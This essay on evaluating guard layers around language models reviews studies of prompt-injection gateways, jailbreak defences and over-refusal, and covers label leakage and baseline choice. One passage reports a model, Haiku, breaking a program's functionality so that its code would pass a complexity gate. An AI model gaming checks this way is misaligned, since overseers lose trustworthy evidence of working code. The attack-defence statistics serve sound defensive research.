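When a gate has several stages, it can also be unclear which stage produced the result. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that screens text for instructions planted to hijack an agent's tool calls. Its early stages settle the clear cases and send borderline inputs to a classifier, and the gateway blocks whatever remains unresolved. They ran 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, to measure how much the classifier contributed.

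The usual method is to switch a stage off and count the decisions that change. Here the count depended on what happened to the inputs that the classifier would have judged:

- If the gateway treated them as allowed, subject to its later checks, 674 decisions changed.
- If it left them unresolved, 135 changed.
- If it treated them as malicious, which is what it does when the classifier fails, 12 changed.

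A more informative test keeps the classifier running but replaces its verdict with a constant. "Always malicious" changed 12 decisions and "always harmless" changed 140 others, so the classifier could affect at most 152 of the 25,000 decisions. All 152 inputs were attacks, so "always malicious" made 12 more correct decisions than the real classifier.

A much stronger classifier in the same position changed only 16 decisions. It correctly cleared 202 harmless inputs, but the gateway's release rules let none of them through. When the researchers moved the classifier to an earlier stage, it changed 1,015 decisions and improved the results.

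BARBICAN is an extreme case, because 97 per cent of the inputs that reached its classifier were attacks. In a simulated gateway built from public classifiers, with a more even mix of inputs and looser release rules, the two methods gave results of similar size. But for 16 of the 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed, contributions were measured by removing or isolating components, and none was tested with a constant verdict, so readers of those studies cannot tell whether a stage's own judgements mattered.

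### Information the gate would not have in use

Granted information is anything the gate receives in the test but would not have in use. It usually comes from the benchmark's labels, a threshold tuned on the test items, or input cleaner than a deployed gate would receive. To measure the distortion, an evaluator can score the gate with and without the extra information and take the difference. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measures this difference for classifiers on tabular data and calls it evaluation inflation.

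Test software sometimes passes the benchmark's labels directly to the gate, as in a South Australian wrapper study (discussed later). Labels can also reach the gate by accident. Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration*, tested language models as judges of 494 descriptions of database code, most of which contained a planted defect. The original record identifiers gave away the answers because they contained either a marker for "clean" or the name of the defect.

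The researchers stopped sending identifiers to the judge and added two automatic checks. The first puts a unique string, called a canary, in every label field and confirms that none appears in the judge's requests, logs or outputs. The second rewrites all the labels and confirms that the requests and outputs stay byte-for-byte identical. For a gate, the second check can catch problems that the first misses. If the software uses a label only to choose the gate's threshold, no canary will appear in the gate's input, but rewriting the labels will change its verdicts.

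Neither check detects a clue inside the item itself. On 247 held-out records, a rule based only on description length reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on clean and on defective records) of 0.88. The three language models reached 0.81 to 0.89, with no statistically significant difference between any of them and the length rule. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes test data with a similar weakness. In several datasets, an AI agent is labeled "infected" exactly when one fixed phrase is present, so a gate that searched for the phrase would get a perfect score. In another file, only 86 of 1,579 positive items contain the phrase. Running a trivial rule as a baseline exposes such clues, and so does scoring the gate on the harm itself instead of the label.

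An evaluator who tunes the threshold on the test items also gives the gate information about the answers, even though its input contains no labels. In *GuardNet* (2026), raising one guard's threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased its F1 score from about 0.77 to 0.92 on a 50-item test set. The paper warns that tuning on the final test set inflates results.

Luck can produce part of such a gain. Suppose a model gets half of 50 items wrong, and a gate gives each answer a random score. By my calculation, the threshold that works best on those 50 items will appear to add about four correct decisions on average, or 8 percentage points. With 500 items, the illusory gain is still almost 3 points.

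To check this, testers can choose the threshold on items they don't use for scoring, as Rafe and Das did for Jev, and keep near-copies on the same side of the split. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that their 25,000 prompts formed 21,807 distinct groups, and they kept each group together. The items used to choose the threshold should also resemble real traffic, which is why *Beyond AUROC* sets thresholds once on a curated set and once on prompts from real users, and scores each on fresh prompts from the same source.

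Giving the gate a cleaner input can distort results even more. In the four combinations of model and disguise that Zhang and colleagues tested, WildGuard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points when it had only the messages as sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it could read the plain requests.

The largest distortion in their study was for another defence, ECSO, which has the model judge its own answer and write a new one if the first seems harmful. When the researchers gave ECSO's checking and rewriting steps the plain request, attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 68 to 5 per cent, a drop of 63 points. When those steps received only what the attacker had sent, the drop was 3 points and not statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval runs from a 13-point reduction in attack success to a 7-point increase, so a modest benefit remains possible.

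The two figures came from runs on different days. When the researchers repeated both runs within one period, the realistic benefit was 11 points, again not significant, and the inflated benefit was within 3 points of its earlier value. In six of seven combinations of model and disguise, the extra information inflated ECSO's benefit by 18 to 60 points. In the seventh, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECSO did slightly better without the extra information.

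The researchers expected the plain request to help ECSO recognise harm, so they supplied it to one step at a time on the two open models. Contrary to their prediction, it made no significant difference to the step that judges the first answer. For one of the two disguises, supplying it to the step that writes the new answer reduced attack success from 48 to 30 per cent on InternVL3 and from 52 to 26 per cent on Pixtral. In that step the model was answering a request whose harmful purpose was explicit, so much of the apparent benefit probably came from the model's own training to refuse.

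Some defences do not benefit from a cleaner input. SemanticSmooth rewords the message several times, has the model answer each version and takes a vote. The plain request was used only in the vote, after the model had written its answers. For one disguise, attack success on InternVL3 fell from 57 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent with or without the plain request.

To check whether the gate received a cleaner input than the sender submitted, an evaluator can log the exact text that reaches each stage and compare it with the original. The evaluator can also delete the plain requests from the test records before the run. If the gate depends on them, its verdicts will change or the software will fail.

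Careful evaluators may still miss the problem, because released test code can supply the extra information without warning. Zhang and colleagues trace their own inflated results to a reference implementation that builds every stage from a single prompt field, which can't distinguish the message an attacker sent from the request in the benchmark. Anyone who copies that code faithfully also copies the fault. The researchers also read the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the two texts side by side without marking which is which. They found no published figure inflated by this fault, so the audit shows a hazard but not a widespread error. One of the programs already keeps the two texts in separate, documented fields, as the researchers recommend.

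## What the gated model should be compared with

An evaluator who reports that a gate beat "the model without the gate" could mean the model with its usual prompt, the model with the gate's rules added to that prompt, or the model asked to check its own answer. Each of these could provide part of the gate's benefit by itself, so the size and meaning of the gain depend on which one the evaluator ran.

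### Six baselines

On the 200 cancellation requests, the model alone made 130 correct decisions and the gated system made 164. Suppose the evaluator now runs five more arms, with these invented results:

| Arm | Correct decisions | Lead of the full gate |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 130 | 34 |
| Model told to review its own answer | 134 | 30 |
| Model given equal extra computation | 138 | 26 |
| Simple gate on the model's stated confidence | 150 | 14 |
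| Prompt-only control | 154 | 10 |
| Gate without its account check | 158 | 6 |

The bare model is the system as it ran before anyone added the gate. If the gated model outperforms it, that shows that the additions as a whole help on these inputs, but not which part helps or whether something simpler would work as well.

The prompt-only control puts the gate's rules into the model's prompt, with nothing outside the model to enforce them. Here it produces 24 of the 34 extra correct decisions, so only the other 10 are evidence for having a gate. The comparison is fair only if the prompt states the rules as precisely as the gate applies them and contains the same facts, such as the account record. Even then, a better-worded prompt might produce the other 10 as well.

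If the gate beats a model told to review its own answer, a second look at each request doesn't by itself explain the benefit. But a review takes only one extra call to the model, and some gates use several. In the equal-computation arm, the model is therefore allowed as much extra computation as the gate uses, which it might use to answer five times and take the most common decision. If the arm uses voting and the gate still beats it, the gate uses the computation better than voting does, though perhaps not better than every other method would.

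The simple confidence gate prompts the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and holds the 50 outputs with the lowest estimates. It is usually harder to beat than the matched-rate random gate, because stated confidence tends to carry some information about correctness. If the tested gate beats it, that shows the tested gate uses information that stated confidence lacks, but not that this information justifies the resources needed to get it.

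Removing one component at a time shows what each adds while the others are in place. A small drop in performance doesn't prove that a component is useless, since another part of the gate may compensate for its removal.

The gate's lead over a stronger baseline is smaller and therefore harder to tell from chance. If the full gate and the prompt-only control differ on 40 requests and the gate is right on 25 of them, McNemar's formula gives 2.5, short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 200 requests, this evaluator could show that the gate beats the bare model but not that it beats the prompt-only control.

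### A gate inside the prompt

Some published "gates" are paragraphs of instructions. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, studied what a language model does when another assistant disagrees with its answer. The model first answers a yes-or-no question about an excerpt from a medical abstract, a scientific abstract or a contract. A second prompt then reports that an assistant specialised in the field gave the opposite answer, and the model answers again. Without a gate, the reported disagreement lowered the accuracy of all five models in the main test, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

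The gate is a short instruction in the second prompt to check whether the excerpt itself supports changing the answer, and to revise only if it does. No outside component checks whether the model followed the instruction, so in the terms used here, the "gated" arm is a prompt-only control. The study shows how much a written rule can achieve, which an external gate for the same task would have to beat, but it can't show what enforcement would add.

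When the other assistant gave only its answer, the written rule cut the number of right answers abandoned by more than half, from 171 to 76 across three models (from 80 to 41 for GPT-4o-mini, 53 to 19 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 38 to 16 for Gemini 2.0 Flash). Corrections of wrong answers rose slightly, from 39 to 45.

Adding a paragraph also makes a prompt longer, and length alone might affect the answers, so Tang and Lin padded the shorter prompts with filler such as "Take a moment to consider the excerpt before responding." But this filler is itself an instruction to be careful, and the ungated prompts contained more of it. The prompts therefore differed in more than the gate, and Tang and Lin describe such tests on four newer models as "prompt-package comparisons, not isolated gate effects".

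They also ran a version without filler, in which only the gate paragraph differed. In this version, the other assistant supported its answer with a two-sentence argument. Each model had 181 to 228 right first answers and 21 to 33 wrong ones.

| Model | Right answers abandoned, no gate | With gate | Wrong answers corrected, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 20.2% | 57.7% | 61.5% |
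| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1% | 24.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.7% | 16.2% | 33.3% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 6.8% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.7% | 8.8% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.9% | 10.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 9.4% | 8.5% | 28.0% | 28.0% |

Only the first drop, for Claude Sonnet 4, is statistically significant (p = 0.013). With seven models tested, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be up to about 9 per cent even if the gate did nothing.

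The arguments seem to have reduced the gate's benefit more than the filler did, perhaps because a model that has just read a plausible argument is more easily convinced that the excerpt supports the change. With both arguments and filler in the prompt, the gate cut the rate of abandoned right answers by 3.9 points for GPT-4o-mini and 6.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. With arguments alone, it cut the rate by 3.5 and 4.5 points, so the filler probably doesn't explain why the benefit shrank so much.

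Padding affects how to interpret the oddest result. In the padded test with arguments, Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answer 3.6 per cent of the time without the gate and 8.5 per cent with it, a significant increase. Without padding, the increase was 2.4 points, which was not significant.

The study also suggests an easily forgotten baseline, keeping the first answer whatever anyone says. If a share *a* of the first answers is right, revision raises accuracy only when the model corrects wrong answers at more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the rate at which it changes right ones. At 90 per cent accuracy, that ratio is nine. For every 100 answers, a model that changes 9 of the 90 right ones must correct 9 of the 10 wrong ones to break even.

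Even with the written gate, none of the seven models in the table reached its break-even ratio. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 45 right answers and corrected 16 wrong ones. All seven models would have done better with a line of code that blocked every revision. But the test favours that rule, because the other assistant always took the opposite side and so was wrong about nine times in ten. A real second assistant would presumably disagree more often when the model was wrong than when it was right.

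Tang and Lin dropped all items labelled "Maybe" or "Neutral", so the results don't directly show how such a rule works on ambiguous inputs.

### Telling the model and enforcing the rule

An evaluator needs both a prompt-only arm and an enforced arm to measure what enforcement adds. Sun's calendar experiment had three arms (Retry, Prompt-Clarify and the decision layer), but the Prompt-Clarify prompt left out some of the layer's rules, such as always asking a question after a failed booking attempt. The layer also used separate model calls to check which details were present and to word the question. Its lead over the prompted model therefore combines the effects of better rules, enforcement and extra computation.

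Sun's second experiment adds an arm called "Prompt (w/ policy)", whose prompt describes how to decide. The task is to find one person in an invented directory of 200 from a partial description. At each turn, the system can ask for a missing attribute, visit a candidate's profile or go back and try another candidate. The Retry arm only keeps visiting candidates. Each figure is the success rate over 20 runs.

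| Situation | Retry | Prompt | Prompt with policy | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matching person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Many matches | 45% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Two matches, wrong one visited first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Many matches, wrong one visited first | 65% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| A failed visit shortens the list of candidates | 60% | 35% | 35% | 100% |

In the first four situations, the layer outperforms the prompt with the policy by at most one run in 20. A difference this small is not evidence that enforcement helps there, but the test is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

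In the last situation, the layer leads by 13 runs in 20, but the two arms have different information. After a failed visit, the layer's code removes other candidates who share an unusual attribute with the rejected person, which cuts the list from five to three. The prompted model never receives the shortened list. That difference could account for the entire lead, and adding the updated list to the prompt would show how much of the lead it explains.

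The bookkeeping rule is also a rule of thumb, because rejecting one person doesn't logically rule out another with the same attribute. Sun added ten people to the directory specifically to create this situation. The arms also differ in how the policy is worded. The layer has exact thresholds, while the prompt's only guidance is that asking first is "usually safer" when there are many candidates.

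*A cheap model with a hard gate beats a frontier model*, a post on a personal blog, reports a small test with more conditions between not mentioning a rule and enforcing it. John Warren had Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models build a small program over several rounds, under simulated deadline pressure. The gate rejects code containing any function above a set level of complexity. Warren built it as part of a product, anchor-guard, and so had a stake in the result. The tool that enforced the rule also scored every arm.

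The five steps were no instruction, a request for clean code, the explicit rules, the rules plus a request for self-review, and the gate, which sends bad code back to be fixed. In an early run, the first two steps left an over-complex function in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of rounds. Warren then ran the last three steps for 30 rounds per model. With the rules alone, Sonnet left an over-complex function in 47 per cent of rounds and Opus in 27 per cent. With self-review added, Sonnet stayed at 47 per cent and Opus fell to 10 per cent. With the gate, Sonnet fell to 3 per cent and Opus to 0 per cent.

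The gate's low figures are close to guaranteed, as Warren acknowledges, because it doesn't let a round end while its own check fails. The more informative result is how often the models broke rules spelled out in their prompts. Hidden tests separately measured whether the program still worked. When Warren put the gate on Haiku, a weaker model, the share of rounds with over-complex functions fell from 93 to 3 per cent. But the share of hidden tests passed dropped to 90 per cent, because Haiku had begun to break the program to pass the gate's check.

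### Asking the model to check itself

Research on self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answers, shows how a better baseline can shrink a gain. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that some earlier gains depended on using the benchmark's correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which gave the model information it would not normally have. Without that help, self-review tended to lower accuracy on reasoning tasks. The paper also found that a simple vote over the same number of answers did better than a debate between copies of a model.

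Kamoi and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field and found similar problems, including weak initial prompts that left easy errors to correct. They concluded that self-correction works best with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. This is a point in favour of external gates, provided their feedback is reliable.

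Newer studies have tested self-review on more recent models. In one arm of their study, Tang and Lin asked the model to reconsider without mentioning another assistant. Their published rates imply that this changed accuracy by between −4.1 and +0.4 points across nine models, so self-review gave at best a negligible gain. Most of the models sampled their answers at random, so some answers would probably have changed if the question had just been repeated. Warren's result for Opus is more favourable to self-review, perhaps because a model can check code against an explicit limit more easily than recheck a judgement about a text.

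Neither study compares the gated model with an ungated model given the same amount of computation. In Warren's test, Opus cost $0.31 per round with self-review and $0.46 with the gate. Warren did not test self-review with the extra $0.15 spent on another round, so part of the gate's lead may come from additional attempts.

### Simple rules as rivals

Sun's third experiment shows why an evaluator should include very simple rules. The system has to decide whether the passages it has retrieved are enough to answer a question, or whether to fetch more. It starts with three passages and can fetch three more, twice. The experiment has four arms:

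- Prompt: the model chooses directly between stopping and fetching.
- DC-LLM: the same model estimates the probability that the passages are sufficient, and a fixed threshold decides.
- DC-Dense: a small text-similarity model supplies the estimate instead.
- DC-Composite: the two estimates are combined.

The informative cases are 50 questions whose answer appears only after at least one fetch. The prompted model succeeded on 14 per cent of them, DC-LLM on 88, DC-Dense on 90 and DC-Composite on 94. (The paper's text gives 12 and 86 per cent for the first two.) In 64 per cent of its failures, the prompted model wrote that the answer was missing but stopped anyway. An instruction to fetch more whenever the answer is missing might have fixed many of these failures, but the experiment has no arm with that instruction in the prompt.

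The test also has no arm that always fetches twice. That rule would succeed on all of the 50 questions because of how Sun selected them. The layer's real advantage over that rule is that it fetches less often. Across all 150 questions in the test, DC-LLM fetched about 1.2 times per question instead of 2, but it missed 6 of the 50 answers. The reduction in fetches may be worth those misses, but it is a much smaller claim than a rise from 14 to 88 per cent.

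DC-Dense plays a similar role to a simple confidence gate. It matched the language model's success rate on the 50 questions but fetched more often when no fetching was needed (1.12 times against 0.62). As with the retuned simple gate that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested, comparing only success rates would have hidden a difference in the resources each gate uses.

### Taking a layer apart

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, tested four guards around a "deep research" system, which plans an investigation, searches the web and writes a report. The guards check the request, the plan, the retrieved sources and the finished report. The researchers added them one at a time to a system built on OpenAI's o4-mini, then swapped the model that powers the guards. They measured defence success, the share of risky requests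 that the system stopped or revised, and over-refusal, the share of benign requests that it refused.

| Guards | Guard model | Defence success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.41% | 13.73% |
| Request | o4-mini | 45.06% | 6.39% |
| Request, plan | o4-mini | 48.43% | 6.51% |
| Request, plan, sources | o4-mini | 50.12% | 6.75% |
| All four | o4-mini | 53.73% | 6.51% |
| All four | GPT-4o | 53.61% | 3.73% |
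| All four | GPT-5 | 62.53% | 5.90% |

Blocking cannot explain the fall in over-refusal from 13.73 to 6.39 per cent, because it can only add to the refusals the model already makes. Either the layer does something other than blocking, or the two figures measure different things.

The layer blocks only the most serious cases and has a language model rewrite the milder ones before passing them on. A rewritten request may no longer trigger a refusal, so part of the gain could come from changing the prompt. But rewriting can help only the benign requests that the guard wrongly flags, because those it correctly recognises as safe pass through unchanged.

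The scoring may explain the rest. The definitions appear to count the model's refusals in the unguarded arm and the guard's verdicts in the guarded one. If so, the count would leave out requests that the guard passed but the model then refused. Revising a risky request also counts as a successful defence, and only the guarded system can score that way.

The denominators are also unclear. The percentages in the table all match whole numbers of requests out of 830, but the benchmark has 828 requests, of which 200 are labelled safe. If the researchers divided needless refusals by the whole set, the over-refusal rates among safe requests would be about four times those in the table. To settle these questions, an evaluator could score the final reports in both arms by the same definition, and test one version of the layer that only blocks and another that only rewrites.

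The order of the guards affects how important each one appears. The request guard accounts for 12.7 of the 21.3 points gained in defence success, but it came first, so it was credited with every case it caught, including those a later guard would also have caught. Removing each guard in turn from the full layer would show what the system loses without it.

Swapping the guard model tests a different kind of component. GPT-4o stopped almost exactly as many risky requests as o4-mini, the study's default, with little more than half the over-refusal, so o4-mini looks like a poor choice. GPT-5 stopped the most. A useful comparison is GPT-5 running the research with no guards, which tests whether the stronger model alone explains the improvement. Huang and colleagues report a defence success rate of 47.34 per cent for that system, about 15 points below o4-mini with GPT-5 guards. The stronger model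 alone therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, although the doubts about scoring apply here too.

### Which baselines a claim needs

A critic can always propose a stronger baseline, such as a better prompt, a larger model or more attempts. No study can run them all, but a study needs only the baselines that test its claim. To choose them, the evaluator can write down the claim, list the ways it could be false even if the measured gain is real, and run one comparison arm for each.

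If a company claims that adding a gate to its support system saves more than it costs, it needs to compare the gated system with the system as it runs today, including any refund rules already in the prompt. Why the gate works doesn't matter for this claim. If the company claims instead that the gate is the cheapest way to get the saving, it also needs to compare it with the prompt-only control and a simple confidence gate, because either might achieve the same saving at a lower cost.

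To show that enforcement adds something to instructions, an evaluator needs a prompt-only control with the same rules and facts. To show that the gate recognises errors, they need to compare it with the random gate, and to show that it does so better than the model itself, they need to compare it with the confidence gate. To show that a particular stage is responsible, they have to remove that stage or replace its verdict with a constant, and should give the saved computation to the rest of the system.

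The inference-time layer proposed in December 2025 would need four baselines: the bare model, a confidence gate at the same coverage, the model with a prompt that states the penalties, and the model without the layer but with the same computation and chance to gather information.

An evaluator who can't run one of the necessary arms can make a narrower claim. Sun's directory experiment, for instance, supports the claim that a layer with an up-to-date list of candidates beats a prompt without one, but not yet the broader claim that control outside the model beats control by prompt.

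## What makes an input ambiguous and which decision is then right

In the example with 200 cancellation requests, the evaluator knew from the start which 100 didn't make clear what the customer wanted, and that the system should hold those requests. In a real test, the evaluator needs evidence for both judgements that comes from neither the model nor the gate. If clear requests end up in the ambiguous group, a gate that holds them needlessly will be scored as correct.

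### Four kinds of ambiguity

An input is ambiguous when more than one decision is defensible on the information the system has. This can happen in at least four ways:

| Kind | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Several meanings | "Cancel my subscription", from a customer with a video plan and a music plan | The customer's answer |
| Missing fact | "Refund my order if it came late", with no delivery date on record | The courier's delivery date |
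| Conflicting evidence | The account record lists a plan as active, but the billing system lists it as cancelled | A check of which record is wrong |
| Disputed rule | The company refunds "serious" outages, and staff disagree on whether two days without music is serious | A ruling from whoever owns the policy |

The last column shows the limits of what a hold can achieve. The customer can say which plan to cancel but can't decide what the company means by "serious". Evaluators should report results separately for each kind of ambiguity, since a gate may handle one well and miss another entirely.

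For example, the gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026), JevAct, turns a company's policy into questions and checks an agent's proposed actions against them. Of 260 labelled actions that would change stored data, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those passed every question because the questions cover the policy but not the user's request. Such a gate would let the model cancel the wrong plan if the policy allows customers to cancel either one.

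An input can be difficult without being ambiguous. Suppose a customer asks whether the music plan works in Norway. The company's terms give one right answer, but the model may lack that information. A better model, or the same model with the terms in its prompt, could answer correctly. By contrast, if a customer's question could refer to either of two plans, no improvement to the model would reveal which one the customer meant. Holding the Norway answer may be sensible if the model is weak, but the question still belongs in the clear group.

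Random variation in the output doesn't prove that an input is ambiguous either. Given "cancel my subscription", a model under greedy decoding picks the same plan every time, but the request is just as ambiguous as under sampling. A model may also vary its answer to the Norway question because it is guessing. A gate can reasonably treat variation as a warning sign, but an evaluator can't use it to decide which inputs are ambiguous.

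Some researchers use "ambiguity" to mean the model's own uncertainty. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, study agents that act step by step in simulated environments, including a household and a web shop. At each step, a gate determines whether the agent consults a critic, which is the same model with a different prompt. The gate's score starts as the entropy of the model's probabilities over the available actions, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means an even spread. The gate adds 1 if the top two actions are nearly tied and calls the critic if the total exceeds 0.4.

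If the model puts 60 per cent on the video plan and 40 per cent on the music plan, the scaled entropy is 0.97, so this gate would call the critic. If the model puts 97 per cent on the video plan, the entropy is 0.19 and the gate would not call it, although the customer's request has not changed. The gate can also call the critic when the request is unambiguous. In one of the shopping examples, the task is to buy a red T-shirt for under $20, and the shop has one at $25 and one at $18. The model split its probability almost evenly between two actions, so the gate called the critic, which picked the $18 shirt. The call was useful, but only one shirt fitted the instruction, so an evaluator should not label the task ambiguous.

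### Establishing ambiguity independently

The most direct way to find out whether an input is ambiguous is to have several people judge it independently, with the information the gate would have and without seeing the model's output. The evaluator keeps every answer, not just the majority view. It helps to ask both what the customer meant and what the system should do. Ten staff members might split six to four over which plan the customer meant, yet all agree that the system should ask. An evaluator who collected only the decisions would see full agreement and might wrongly label the request clear.

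Raters also disagree when they are careless or the instructions are vague. Including some clearly unambiguous items gives a rough measure of this, because disagreement on those items has little to do with ambiguity.

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) invented 30 business decisions and planted three ambiguities in each, chosen from four types: missing context, vague terms, contradictions and wording with several readings. To check their items, they had three management experts classify a sample of 15 tasks by the level of decision and the types of ambiguity. On average, two experts agreed 82 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73.

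Later, 16 managers rated the quality of a model's decisions in ten scenarios, and the average correlation between two managers' ratings was only 0.16. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes a high correlation hard to get. Still, people who agree about what is unclear in a task may disagree about which decision is good.

A second method is to write a clear twin for each ambiguous input. For "cancel my subscription", one twin keeps the same words but comes with an account record that shows only one active plan. Another keeps the original record but changes the request to "cancel my music subscription". The twin with identical wording is the stricter control, because a gate that only reacts to short or vague-sounding requests will hold both versions. The reworded twin tests whether the gate responds to the detail that resolves the ambiguity.

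*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies this idea to agents that use tools. It pairs tasks that are ambiguously specified, or that lack a necessary detail, with variants on which the agent should act, and runs them in an environment where actions have effects. XSTest (2023) is an earlier, related test set designed mainly to expose needless refusals. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

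The evaluator can also start with a clear item and delete a fact to make it ambiguous. Suppose a customer writes "cancel the plan I took out in March", and the record shows that the music plan started in March. If the evaluator deletes the start dates, the system can't tell which plan the customer means, but the evaluator still knows. If the gate asks a question, a simulated customer can supply the deleted fact, and the evaluator can check whether the system cancels the right plan. Cancelling the music plan without the dates is still the wrong decision, even though it matches the known answer, because the system had no good reason to choose that plan.

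Deleting a fact from a record may not make it ambiguous, either because another part of the record, such as an invoice, still reveals the fact or because the fact didn't matter. Having people judge the shortened version will usually catch both problems.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues instead made clear versions by adding information. The experts answered clarifying questions about each task, and the answers went into the text, giving versions with three, one and no ambiguities. These additions changed more than the clarity. In one scenario, a company has to decide how to launch an AI companion that users become dependent on. The clear version adds that the company now puts users' health first and that strict regulation is coming, which favours one of the options. (The model chose that option in both versions.)

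Across all tasks, the average score for respecting constraints rose from 3.15 out of 5 on the most ambiguous versions to 4.53 on the clear ones. But the clear versions spell out constraints that the ambiguous ones leave vague, so the rise may partly come from easier scoring.

### How the choice of items can bias the result

Choosing ambiguous inputs because the model got them wrong in an earlier run can make a gate look effective when it does nothing. Suppose an evaluator has 200 ambiguous requests. On 100 of them the model acts wrongly in 80 per cent of runs, and on the other 100 in 20 per cent. A single run produces about 100 failures, 80 from the harder group and 20 from the easier one. The evaluator keeps these 100 requests, adds a gate that does nothing, and runs the model again. The expected number of failures is 80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 68, so the gate appears to have prevented 32 errors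 out of 100.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people select items for an extreme result, some items qualify through bad luck, and their next result tends to be closer to their average. Running the ungated arm again on the selected items fixes this particular error, because both arms would then average 68 failures.

Replaying the gate on the 100 stored failures cannot test for false holds, because every stored output is wrong. A gate that holds everything would get a perfect score.

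Selecting items because the gate flagged them hides the errors it missed. In the example with 200 requests, a test on only the 50 held outputs would show the gate to be right 84 per cent of the time but leave out the 18 wrong actions it passed. The test also couldn't show whether a rival gate would catch those 18. Choosing items on which the model has low confidence causes a similar bias when the gate relies on that confidence.

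Failures are still useful for improving a gate, provided the test items stay separate. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes EvaluatorDPT, a classifier that answers YES (act), NO (block) or TBD (defer). The last stage of training used 323 examples based on the classifier's earlier errors, while the test set stayed fixed. Results on that set showed that the extra training left the overall score almost unchanged, at about 0.825, but reduced the rate of high-confidence errors from 5.6 to 4.9 per cent.

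The simplest protection is to choose the test items before the model or the gate has run on them. An evaluator who wants realistic inputs can draw a random sample of real requests and have people label all of them, including those that caused no trouble.

### Which decision is right

The best response to an ambiguous input depends on how bad a mistake would be and on who can settle the question, so holding is not always right.

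- **Answer the likeliest reading.** Someone who asks about the weather in Paris almost certainly means the one in France, and a wrong guess costs one more message.
- **State the readings.** If a customer with two plans asks when "the subscription" ends, the system can give both dates. This works for information, but rarely for actions.
- **Ask.** This suits a costly action where the customer knows the missing fact.
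- **Defer.** A member of staff may be able to interpret a disputed rule, or find out which of two conflicting records is wrong.
- **Refuse.** This is right if every plausible reading breaks a rule, or if nobody can settle the question in time and a mistake would do lasting harm.

A gate that holds an output cannot list the possible readings of the input. If raters think listing them is the best response, the evaluator needs to decide in advance how to score a gate that returns a clarifying question instead.

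A question helps only if the answer leads to a better result. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested a gate that uses a signal from inside the model to decide when a request lacks information. The gate's questions were warranted 74 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 54 to 58 per cent for a random gate. It did nearly as well as a gate given the true labels, but neither of these two produced better final task results than a rival method the paper calls consolidation. For one model, Qwen, even the gate given the true labels did no better than the plain model.

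Results like these depend on the simulated user. In one version of the test, the user answered questions from a script of details not yet revealed, and the best gate kept asking until the script ran out. No real gate could do this, because it would need to know the script's length. With a user who couldn't answer, asking only added overhead. The gate in *Think Before You Act* made all eight agents more reliable on telecom tasks, but the gain did not appear with a different simulated user, where the change was −1.8 points (95 per cent interval −7.9 to 4.4).

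The wording of the question also matters. *AgentAbstain* reviews earlier benchmarks and reports that models often invent a missing detail instead of asking for it, and struggle to ask good questions even when they detect the ambiguity. In Sun's calendar experiment, the model asked for a start time it already had. Evaluators should therefore score the decision to ask separately from the question itself.

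### Three ways to score a disputed item

Suppose ten members of staff judge a request to "cancel my subscription" from a customer who has barely used the video plan. Five would ask which plan the customer means, three would cancel the video plan, one would cancel the music plan and one would pass the case to a colleague. The model alone cancels the video plan. With the gate, the system asks. The scoring method decides whether the gate helped:

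| Scoring method | Model alone | With gate | Gate's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, from a rater who chose the video plan | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| One label, the most common choice | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Acceptable set: any decision that at least three raters chose | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of raters who made the same decision | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

A single label works well on clear items, where nearly all raters agree, but on this item the result depends on who supplied the label. If the evaluator picked one of the ten raters at random, the gate's average effect would be 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. The score based on the share of raters is also +0.2, and it doesn't depend on which rater is picked.

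Scoring against a set of acceptable decisions avoids marking a defensible decision wrong, but the set depends on a cut-off. If the evaluator required four raters instead of three, asking would be the only acceptable decision and the effect would change from 0 to +1. A generous set also makes it hard to show that any gate helps, because the model's guesses count as right.

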